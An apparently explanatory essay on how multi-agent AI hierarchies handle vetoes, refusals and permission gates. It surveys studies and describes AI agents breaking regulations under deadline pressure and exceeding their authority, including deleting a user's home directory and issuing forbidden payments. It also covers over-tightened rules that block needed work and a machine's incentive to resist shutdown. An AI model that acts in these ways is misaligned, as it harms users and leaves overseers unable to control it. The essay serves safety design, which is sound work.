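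Ability could outweigh the labels. Barkett also paired GPT-4.1-nano with an older and weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which deferred in 78% of trials regardless of which model had the senior title. GPT-4.1-nano deferred in only 37% when it had the title. Deferring to a stronger model makes sense when judging film reviews, but an executor that defers to a stronger planner might drop a correct objection based on records the planner never read. These are old models and an easy task, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents, but a developer can easily avoid calling an executor "junior" in its instructions.

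The most relevant of the three studies gave the agents a rule that conflicted with what their employer wanted. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and recommend a supplier. A regulation on purchases over $1,000 concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for the order, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and delivered faster.

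Ten of the twelve models complied every time when given a plain command to use certified suppliers and no other pressure. Across all the wordings and fines in the main experiment, compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. Mentioning a small fine and a low chance of an audit often reduced compliance, seemingly because the models then treated the fine as the price of an option they could choose, rather than treating that option as forbidden. For example, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time with the plain command, but only 34% of the time when also told about the small fine.

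Pressure from above reduced compliance further. When the prompt included a manager's blanket permission to use any supplier, compliance fell to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. A board policy of minimising costs reduced compliance even more. Urgency had the largest effect on every model. When an employee mentioned a deadline and the prompt described only a weakly enforced regulation, no model complied more than 9% of the time. Adding an instruction to follow the law whatever the user asked brought only one of the twelve models, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to full compliance.

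Direct orders were less effective than deadlines at getting a model to break a regulation. When an employee acknowledged the regulation and insisted on overriding it, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B still followed the regulation 67% of the time, compared with 9% under urgency. An executor may therefore refuse a direct demand to break a rule but give way when a planner says the disk will be full in ten minutes.

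Some of these failures are not clear violations, because the tests of managers, boards and deadlines used a softer wording. It described the regulation without commanding anyone to follow it, so a model could reasonably have thought it had some choice. The individual percentages are also rough, since each combination had at most 25 usable runs. But all twelve models failed under the deadline, which is hard to attribute to chance.

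In 96% of 6,743 violations, the agent knew about the regulation and mentioned it in its written explanation, but still recommended an uncertified supplier. An executor that does this mentions the problem instead of vetoing the order, as it should. A developer could have software pause any order for which the executor's explanation mentions a conflict with a rule. This would miss the other 4% of violations, in which the explanation didn't mention the regulation. Some of the most compliant models had the highest share of these violations.

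When an employee replied with a neutral request to double-check, most models kept a compliant answer 80% to 100% of the time and often corrected a non-compliant one. But GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, tended to abandon its compliant answers and keep its violations. News about other companies also had a strong effect. After the prompt mentioned that a similar company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance under weak enforcement rose from 8% to 92%. News that another company had escaped an audit lowered compliance, though the drop was statistically clear in only two models.

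### What executors cannot see

An executor can refuse on good grounds only if it knows the limits of its authority. Even an agent that receives its instructions directly from the user often misjudges those limits. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 tasks built from 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its authority. In one, a user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum, and the agent posts a reply from the user's account. In 6,864 runs with four models in three agent programs, the agents exceeded their authority 19.2% of the time.

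Longer reasoning barely changed the rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% when the models reasoned briefly and 19.1% when they reasoned at length. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so attackers were not the main cause. The agents may have been more suspicious of an obvious attack than of an ordinary reason to do a little extra.

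Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overreach, since more careful agents may also ask more. The simulated user also always answered and never approved anything out of bounds, whereas a busy supervisor might fail to answer or approve something they shouldn't. Agents asked in only about a third of runs, with Claude Sonnet 5 asking most often (45.6%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often (8.3%). *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when they are acting than their own judgements suggest they should, so an executor may carry on even when it would judge that it should stop and ask.

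All of these agents worked alone and had the user's own words. An executor in a hierarchy has only the planner's version, which may leave out the limits the user set. In July 2026 a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case as the reason to test whether a user's limits survive delegation.

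They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for work but reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents have to check supplier payments and prepare them as a batch, but may not issue any payment until the user agrees. The agents have tools for both the permitted and the forbidden actions. Nobody attacks the system or tries to mislead it. The researchers ran the same tasks with a single agent, with networks of equal agents that could pass work to one another, and with hierarchies in which one to three levels of supervisors divided the work among executors. The averages for five models were as follows.

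| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 94% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy with two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

Hierarchies completed more of the work but also took far more actions that the user had reserved. The number of agents does not explain the difference, because a network of eight equals had as many agents doing tasks as the deepest hierarchy, yet its rate stayed below 1%. Deeper hierarchies also involve more handoffs and tool calls, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase comes from the extra levels.

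The single agents did far better in *MasDrift* than in the tests of Zhang, Li and colleagues, probably because every user in *MasDrift* stated the limits explicitly. But even explicit limits were sometimes lost or weakened when agents delegated the work. More than 70% of these failures happened at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. The executors then had the tools to issue the payments but no record that the user had forbidden them.

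A capable executor can partly make up for this. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a hierarchy, the limit was missing or weaker by the time it reached the executor in almost half of tasks, but the agents took a forbidden action in only 1.0%. When Sol led and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did the work, the limit was lost about as often, but forbidden actions rose to 24.9%. These results are some of the best evidence for relying on executors' judgement, since the stronger ones mostly held back without an explicit instruction. But relying on it is risky, because companies save the most money by pairing a strong planner with cheap executors. Testing Sol alone would have revealed little about how the mixed team behaves.

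Xu and colleagues also compared two ways of preserving the limits. In the first, a separate agent reads the user's original request, writes a rule for each tool and keeps the rules outside the hierarchy. Software checks every tool call against them, whatever the planner said. This reduced forbidden actions in every combination of models, and overall task completion fell by only 1.6 percentage points. In the second, each agent passes the rules on to the next and may tighten but never loosen them. This stopped all the forbidden actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls that the tasks required and cut completion by as much as 36.3 points.

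The second method failed because agents in the middle could not predict what the executors would need, so they tightened the rules too far. Executors that had to guess their limits could easily produce the same kind of false veto. The first method gives the veto to a separate mechanism, but an executor could use the same record. An executor that could read the supervisor's request to "cut storage costs" beside the planner's order to delete 40,000 accounts would at least know that the supervisor never mentioned customers. In the main tests, the software approved every call that needed the user's confirmation, so the results do not show how the method would work when a person answers.

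An executor with a copy of the request still can't see the whole job, so someone can divide a harmful job into parts that each look harmless to the agent that receives them. Missing information can also cause false vetoes. For example, the executor may refuse to delete accounts with unspent credit because it doesn't know that the company refunded the credit last week. Its veto is therefore most useful for problems it can point to in its own material, such as a credit balance, a missing backup or a command that reaches beyond the named folder. It should pause the order and send that evidence to someone who can see the rest of the job. If only the planner receives the evidence, the agent that made the mistake decides whether the objection is valid.

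## Giving the veto to a separate safety agent or mechanism

A separate enforcer can judge an executor's objection more impartially than the planner, because it has no plan of its own to defend. It may be another language model or ordinary software that applies fixed rules. A model can recognise problems that nobody wrote a rule for, while fixed rules cost less to run, are more predictable and give a result that an agent's arguments can't change. With either kind, much depends on who repairs the work that the enforcer stops.

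### Reviewers and safety leads in AI teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. The manager divided a programming job into eight modules and gave one to each coder. All nine agents ran on the same model, and the coders could not message one another. The study tested five Anthropic models, typically with about 30 runs per model in each arrangement.

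In the first task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated no one unnecessarily would have to treat 27 people to catch 95% of cases, which would bring the average cost to $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to choose between them.

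Teams chose the cheaper option more often than single agents. Compared with single agents, teams caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. The gap was only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

In the second task, the agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation. The misinformation tended to attract more views, so the program again had to trade safety against business. On this task, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other four models. Developers therefore can't use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on another task, to predict how the team will behave.

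The researchers then tried to close the gap by adding reviewers. A coder could not mark its module as finished until a reviewer approved it, which gave the reviewer a veto. They tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed each other, and the manager as the only reviewer. None of these reliably brought teams back to the level of single agents, even when the researchers instructed reviewers to test the safety of the whole system and request changes if they found a problem.

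A named safety lead worked better. The manager made one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any coder's files. In another arrangement, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and gave every coder a copy. The table gives the average improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Reliable articles recommended |
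|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The averages hide large differences between models. On the sepsis task, the lead alone improved Mythos Preview's result by 79 points but had no effect on Opus 4.1's. Combining the lead and specification was the most reliable arrangement. It restored the single-agent level on the sepsis task and came within a few points of it on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind.

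In a third set of tasks, the enforcer was closer to being truly separate. Teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with harmful projects such as evading sanctions. An ethics lead sat outside the normal chain of delegation and had authority over the whole team. With Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap on these tasks, an AI judge scored teams with an ethics lead higher on ethics than a single agent.

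### Blocking work and repairing it

The reviewers could approve a module or ask its author for changes, while the safety lead could find and fix a fault anywhere in the program. The lead's wider reach matters when each module looks acceptable but the modules cause harm in combination. For example, one coder might estimate each patient's risk and another might set a limit on spending, both reasonably, but the finished program sends half the sepsis patients home. A reviewer who reads either module may find nothing to reject, but a lead who runs the whole program will see the missed patients and can change whichever module is easier to fix.

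An AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. With the other factors held constant, the share of cases caught was 36 points higher in runs where an agent tried to fix the harm. It was 18 points lower in runs where an agent noticed harm, probably because a bad program has more harm to notice. These are correlations, since the researchers did not control which agents noticed or acted, but they fit the idea that detection helps mainly when someone acts on it.

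Permission to repair was not enough. Every coder could already edit the shared files, and in one version of the sepsis task all eight were instructed to fix any safety problem they found, in any module. Neither this instruction nor telling them to escalate problems to the manager reliably got the problems fixed. An agent that shares a responsibility with seven others can easily leave it to them, so the repair needs to be assigned to a specific agent.

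A lead that can change any file has more than a veto, because it can replace other agents' work with its own and introduce a new mistake that nobody checks. A developer could avoid this by having the enforcer block the faulty work, a named agent repair it, and the enforcer test the result. In the running example, the permission gate would stop the deletion of the 40,000 accounts, a named executor would remove the accounts with unspent credit from the list, and the gate would check the new list. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this division of work, but it is a reasonable inference from their results.

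All five models tested belong to Anthropic's Claude family, and other developers' models may behave differently in teams. The experiments also deliberately set two goals against each other, so a "safer" team was one that accepted higher costs or fewer views. A program that treated every patient would have scored perfectly on safety. The results are therefore better evidence about how a team chooses between two goals than about how well an enforcer recognises an order that is plainly wrong.

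Finding a fault and fixing it are separate skills, even for one agent. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten command-line agents almost always checked their own solutions. On average, they caught 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of those they caught, so only about 30% of wrong solutions were corrected.

A refusal is more useful if it identifies the problem. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that telling a coding agent once which test had failed helped about as much as three rounds of insisting that something was wrong. "Three accounts on this list hold unspent credit" is a better refusal than "this list looks unsafe", and the message should go to the agent that will make the repair as well as to the planner. *BOBA* also found that models reviewing a finished program barely did better than chance, which may partly explain why the reviewers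 in the team experiments achieved so little.

### Inspectors for faulty agents

Programming exercises with a clear right answer avoid the problem of conflicting goals. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent in a team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They then tried two remedies. In the first, the Challenger, they told every agent that it could challenge the others' work. The second, the Inspector, was an extra agent that intercepted all messages and corrected any errors.

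The table gives the percentage of programming problems solved by a team of three agents: an analyst, a faulty coder and a tester.

| Condition | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Inserted errors | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Together, the Inspector and the Challenger recovered 96% of the loss from faulty instructions and 93% of the loss from inserted errors, and they did little damage when nothing was wrong. Each did better than the other against one of the two kinds of fault, so the experiment does not show that a separate inspector is better than executors that raise objections.

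These conditions favour an enforcer, because the exercises were short and the instructions for both remedies warned that one of the agents might be bad. The Inspector could also repair faulty messages as well as block them. In other tests, the agents were easy to mislead. When a bug was marked as corrected in a code comment, teams of all six designs in the study accepted code that was still wrong. This supports Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's own prose from the transcript before its classifier reads it.

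A later retest found much weaker results on longer jobs. In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) had teams of agents build complete desktop and web applications, and corrupted the agents' outputs by replacing, deleting and shuffling words. The Challenger and Inspector together still flagged 86% of the affected agents on desktop applications and 75% on web ones, but the success rate fell from 68% to 47% on desktop and from 45% to 14% on web.

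Lee and colleagues' own method also flagged 75% of affected agents on the web applications, yet teams using it succeeded 54% of the time. The method first asks an agent to redo its work, then replaces the agent if the work keeps failing the checks. When the researchers kept the checks but removed the replacement step, success on the web applications under a mixture of faults fell from 50% to 4%. Some of those faults made agents crash, which criticism cannot fix. The comparison with the older remedies deserves some caution because Lee and colleagues were testing their own method against them. The comparison between two versions of their method is less open to that objection, and it again suggests that an enforcer needs a working means of repair.

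An enforcer also needs reliable evidence. Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did the least damage in hierarchies, where performance fell by 5.5%, compared with 10.5% in flat teams and 23.7% in chains. They attribute this to a higher-level agent that compares several versions of an answer. But in *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when messages between agents were lost, delayed or damaged, hierarchies completed 3.2% of tasks, compared with 53.0% for flat teams.

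Most of that difference arose at the last handoff, where agents send their results and evidence to a verifier or decision maker. Flat teams often had a second route for the same information. About a fifth of all failures gave no immediate warning, and the share rose to 76% when only part of a message was missing. A gate that gets the account list through the planner could therefore approve the deletion without detecting that the column of credit balances is missing. The gate is safer if it reads the balances from the database and blocks the deletion when it can't.

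### Interlocks, backup controllers and shields

Engineers have long given vetoes to mechanisms that need no judgement. The simplest is an interlock, which makes an action impossible while some condition holds. For example, opening the door of a microwave oven cuts the power to the part that produces the microwaves, whatever the settings on the control panel.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a well-known example of why interlocks should be separate from the software they protect against. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. The Therac-25 relied on software instead, and between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported in their 1993 investigation that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same errors, but its interlocks had limited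 the damage to blown fuses.

An interlock is enough when stopping is safe. An aircraft in flight cannot simply stop, so the enforcer needs something safe to switch to. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify thoroughly, and a decision module that chooses between them. It works as follows:

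1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module works out where the system could be by the time of the next check.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from every one of those positions, the command goes ahead.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

A warehouse cart with a top speed of 4 metres per second might have a simple controller that only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. From top speed the cart needs v²/2a = 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the cart every tenth of a second, the cart can travel another 0.4 metres before the next check. The simple controller therefore has to take over when an obstacle is 4.4 metres away. Engineers need to verify the brakes, the distance sensor and the switching rule, but the complex controller can be a learned system that nobody fully understands. Sha's own example is the Boeing 777,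 which has a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

Software agents have a similar point of no return. If a database keeps deleted records for 24 hours and restoring them takes six hours, an enforcer that discovers a wrong deletion has to start the recovery within 18 hours of the deletion. If it checks only once an hour, it should act by hour 17.

A shield applies the same idea to each action a learned system takes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues start with a safety rule and a rough model of what each action could do. Before the system runs, software calculates the set of safe states, from which the system can keep to the rule whatever happens around it. While the system runs, the shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it is also safe.

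One of their examples is a water tank that must not overflow. Suppose the tank holds 100 litres, the level can rise by up to 2 litres a second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve could then add 6 litres, so the shield has to forbid opening it once the level is above 94 litres. A check based only on the current level would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres and could not then prevent an overflow.

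A shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, or it can replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. Only the first is a veto in the strict sense. Either way, the safety guarantee depends on the shield's model of the environment. If the level in the tank could actually rise by 3 litres a second, the shield could let the agent open the valve at 94 litres and cause an overflow.

### Permission gates for AI agents

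In a hierarchy of AI agents, the counterpart of these mechanisms is the permission gate. *Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy built around one. The user submits a task with a list of the capabilities the agents may use for it. The planner divides the task into subtasks and gives each one only some of those capabilities. Software checks the plan against the user's list before work starts. A trusted gateway then intercepts every request an agent makes to a tool or a language model, and blocks any that the agent's subtask doesn't permit.

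A malicious agent could try to get around the gateway by persuading the planner to grant it more access. So when a subtask fails, the agent has to choose the reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives none of the agent's other text. Any revised plan has to pass the same checks as the original.

*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of agents for drug discovery. In its strict mode, ordinary code gives each agent only the tools for its role, so an agent that searches the scientific literature cannot start a computationally demanding simulation. This resembles the shield that removes unsafe actions in advance, whereas Kaer's gateway checks each request as it comes. Mozi also pauses for a human expert at the most uncertain stages of the work.

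A list of permitted tools does not prevent an agent from misusing a tool it needs. Mallick and colleagues explicitly leave out the case of an agent that deletes data it is allowed to access, which is exactly the danger with the dormant accounts. The gate there has to check the details of each deletion as well as the tool. It could work like this:

1. The executor sends the gate a list of accounts to delete. It has no other way to reach the database.
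2. The gate adds the number of accounts on the list to the number already deleted under the same order, and compares the total with the supervisor's limit.
3. It reads each account's balance, last login and latest backup from the database, without relying on anything in the request.
4. If every account meets the conditions, the gate runs the deletion and records it.
5. If any account fails, the gate deletes nothing and returns the accounts that failed, with the reason for each.

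No language model takes part in these steps, so a persuasive message from the planner has no effect on them. The running total also prevents the planner from avoiding the limit by splitting the deletion into batches.

The main weakness of fixed rules is that they repeat their author's omissions. *VerifierBench* (2026) describes a program that an AI agent wrote to check other agents' work. The program rejected a harmless read-only query that the task allowed, because the agent had left the tool off the list of permitted ones. A gate for the accounts would make the same kind of error every time if nobody had thought about test accounts with fictitious balances.

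### Comparing fixed rules with model judges

*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a pilot study that counted what fixed rules and model judges each contributed. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had to answer five questions that each required several searches. The fixed rules checked simple properties, such as whether there was an answer and whether the answer to a "who" question was a person or organisation. The judges were separate calls to the same model that checked whether the plan would answer the question and whether the evidence supported the answer.

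The fixed rules rejected 24 pieces of work, and 8 of these rejections led to a correction. The judges rejected 3, and 1 of these led to a correction. A correction means that the agent tried again and gave a different answer that passed the check, though the new answer may still have been wrong. One in three rejections led to a correction under both methods, but each judgement needed another call to the model, while the rules needed none.

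The totals may understate the judges' effectiveness, because three of the five versions of the system had fixed rules, only one had judges, and the judges saw only work that had already passed the rules. The study also had only 47 runs and used one small model to judge its own work.

The judge of plans rejected all five plans it saw, usually because the plan did not guarantee that two things would turn out to be the same. No plan can guarantee what a search will find, so the planner could never satisfy this objection. After the rejections, the system went ahead without a plan, which happened to help. Runs that followed a plan produced 1 correct answer in 12, while runs without one produced 12 in 15. The final answers alone would therefore make the judge look good, even though it would have blocked a good plan just as readily.

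The version with fixed rules and no planner answered eight of ten questions correctly, and the version without any checks answered none. But the version with fixed rules also had software that stopped the agent from repeating the same search, and the unchecked agents often failed because they repeated searches. The study therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

Fixed rules also missed errors that can't be detected without understanding the question. In one run, the agent had to identify an explorer in four steps. It named the wrong man at the second step, and the later steps depended on that mistake. Each result was the right type of answer and appeared in the source documents, so it passed every rule. In informal tests with larger models, Afoud and Wu more often saw fluent answers that the evidence did not support, and the judge caught some that no rule had.

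The judges made only one correction, when an agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. The researchers later wrote a three-line rule that would catch the same error. They suggest using model judges heavily during development, writing a rule for each error the judges catch repeatedly, and keeping the judges in the finished system only for errors that a rule cannot describe. For the dormant accounts, a rule can check for unspent credit, while a model is better suited to noticing that "cut storage costs" probably wasn't an instruction to delete customers.

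### When a local enforcer should have priority

A safety mechanism and a person may give opposite orders when there is no time to resolve the conflict. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision warning systems, which coordinate with each other, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and the Boeing's crew followed the warning system. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

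The accident would probably have been prevented if both crews had followed the warnings or both had followed the controller. If both had obeyed the warnings, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. If both had followed only the controller, who had given the Boeing no order, the Boeing would have stayed level as the Tupolev passed below. The German accident investigators found that the international rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in much the same way 17 months earlier.

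Since ICAO changed its procedures in 2003, pilots have had to follow the onboard warning even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The controller must not try to redirect them until they report that the conflict is over. The warning system is better placed to decide in those few seconds because it tracks the other aircraft directly and coordinates the two escape manoeuvres. The controller at Überlingen was working alone at two stations and did not know what instructions the crews had received from the system.

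The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of giving a local mechanism too much power. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply and might stall. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and activated again a few seconds after each time the pilots corrected it. The aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. A second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed another 157.

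Pilots could disconnect the motor that MCAS used, but Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals, so the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a fault in something they didn't know existed. The Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor but then could not move the controls by hand against the force of the air. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and does nothing if they disagree substantially. It also acts only once each time the sensors indicate a steep angle, and it can no longer overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

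The earlier rule for when a veto pays also helps to decide who should win such a conflict. As before, p is the share of dangerous cases, and d and f are the enforcer's rates of detection and false alarms. The new quantity is m, the chance that the person misses a danger that the enforcer has detected. L is the loss if the person wrongly prevails, and C is the loss if the enforcer does. Since the enforcer's priority only helps with dangers that the person misses, it is worthwhile when:

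p·d·m·L > (1 − p)·f·C

Suppose 100 of a million situations are dangerous. The enforcer detects 90 of them, and the person misses half of those, which leaves 45 conflicts in which the enforcer is right. The enforcer also raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 safe situations, which adds about 100 conflicts in which the person is right. The enforcer should then have priority only if L is more than about 2.2 times C.

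A gate that blocks a deletion easily meets this condition, because a short delay does far less harm than losing thousands of customers' records. MCAS would not meet it with these numbers, because pushing the nose down by mistake can destroy the aircraft, just as a stall can, so C is about as large as L. If comparing two sensors cut false alarms to one in a million, there would be about one wrongful conflict for every 45 justified ones, and giving MCAS priority would be reasonable even when both errors are equally harmful.

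The collision warning does well on every part of the comparison. It is designed for a single danger that it can measure directly, so f is low. A false alarm usually causes only a brief, harmless change of altitude, so C is low. m is high because a controller who had noticed the danger would normally have separated the aircraft long before the warning sounded.

The calculation assumes that the dispute must be settled immediately. When an order can safely wait, the enforcer needs priority only until a person has reviewed the dispute, and it should show that person what it detected. For example, if the service that reports on backups fails, the gate might find no backup for any of the 40,000 accounts and block the whole deletion. A supervisor who sees "no backup found for any account" will probably suspect the service, and can check the backups directly before deciding whether to override the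 gate.

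## Deciding when an AI agent may refuse a human

Suppose the permission gate blocks the deletion of the dormant accounts, and the supervisor reads the reason and orders the agents to go ahead anyway. An agent that still refuses is overruling a human rather than a planner. It may be right to refuse if, for example, the supervisor is destroying evidence before an audit. But it may also be wrong about the facts, the law or the supervisor's reasons.

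### What developers' rules allow

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the current constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, as a crucial part of their training. OpenAI's equivalent is its *Model Spec* (2025), quoted here from the 27 October 2025 version. OpenAI has revised it since, including on 18 August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* list no later change to the rules on whose orders a model should follow.

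OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable rules, the developer's instructions and the user's. A model should refuse an instruction only if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. Most of the fixed rules prohibit things, such as contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm or breaking the law. A model may object to an order that seems to go against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. OpenAI wrote in a 2026 explanation of this approach that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously.

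Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement. Its constitution, as quoted by the law and national security website Lawfare, compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Claude may decline a task it judges sufficiently unethical, even if Anthropic gives the order. It should then act as a "transparent conscientious objector", which means it may keep its reasons private but must not pretend to help while deliberately doing poor work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, considers it a good rule for people too. The constitution also warns Claude against using refusal as leverage. A refusal should withdraw Claude's own help and leave the rest of the decision to others.

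The two sets of rules would often produce the same result. If the supervisor orders a deletion that merely looks like a bad business decision, both would have the agent explain its concern and then carry out the order. If the supervisor wants to destroy records that a court has ordered the company to keep, both would have the agent refuse. They are more likely to differ over an order that is legal but cruel, such as deleting a memorial page an hour before a family's funeral service. Claude could refuse on ethical grounds, whereas an OpenAI model would need a rule that forbids the deletion.

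Orders from other agents carry less weight under both documents. Under the Model Spec, a tool's output has no authority of its own, but a model may act on it when doing so fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. Only the original user or developer can expand an agent's limits. An agent that delegates work must ensure its subagents keep to the same limits.

Anthropic's constitution says that if an agent without the authority to approve something tells Claude that someone else approved it, Claude should treat this as a report of an approval rather than the approval itself. It also says that authority can't grow as it passes down a chain, and that Claude should check an approval against other information before taking a harmful or irreversible step. An executor that reads "the supervisor has approved the deletion" in the planner's message should therefore look for the supervisor's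 own words. *MasDrift* found that those words often get lost in the first handoff, so the executor needs access to a record of them to follow this rule.

Under both companies' rules, an agent may sometimes refuse a task, such as deleting accounts, but it may never refuse an order to stop. Claude may object to being shut down or retrained, but it may not use deception, sabotage or escape to prevent either. OpenAI bars its models from evading shutdown and requires every agreed task to have a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new one. Subagents must also obey requests to stop.

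OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. A company that relies on an agent to refuse, or to accept a refusal, still has to test whether the agent does so.

### What an uncertain machine gains by deferring

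A machine that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) showed that this reason can disappear if the machine is uncertain about what people want.

The game has two players, a human and a machine whose goal is to do whatever is best for the human. The machine has a possible action but only an uncertain estimate of how much the human would gain or lose from it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the machine off.

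Suppose deleting a batch of accounts would save the company $10,000 if nobody needs them and cost it $20,000 if somebody does. If the machine puts the chance that nobody needs them at 70%, the expected gain from deleting them at once is 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $20,000 = $1,000. If it first asks a human who always knows the right answer, the accounts are deleted only if nobody needs them, so the expected gain is 0.7 × $10,000 = $7,000. The table also gives the results for other beliefs and for a human who decides wrongly 10% of the time.

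| Chance that deletion is right | Delete at once | Don't delete | Ask a human who is never wrong | Ask a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | $9,700 | $0 | $9,900 | $8,890 |
| 70% | $1,000 | $0 | $7,000 | $5,700 |
| 30% | −$11,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $1,300 |

Asking a human who is never wrong is the best choice in every row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a machine gains by letting a rational human decide as long as the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

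The bottom row is the most relevant to refusal. Here the machine estimates the deletion is probably a mistake, so it would refuse if it acted on its own judgement. But it does better by asking if the human is wrong less than about 18% of the time. An executor in this position should pause, explain its doubts to the supervisor, and then accept the answer.

The top row shows when the argument fails. A machine that is 99% sure should ask only if the human is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it is fairly sure what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

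Overconfidence is therefore dangerous. If the true chance that deleting the accounts is right is 70% but the machine estimates it at 99%, it won't ask a human who is wrong 10% of the time. It calculates that deleting the accounts at once will gain $9,700 on average. The true average is $1,000, and asking would have raised it to $5,700.

The paper also gives a formula for the machine's incentive to wait, Δ, when its beliefs about the value of the action follow a bell curve:

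Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

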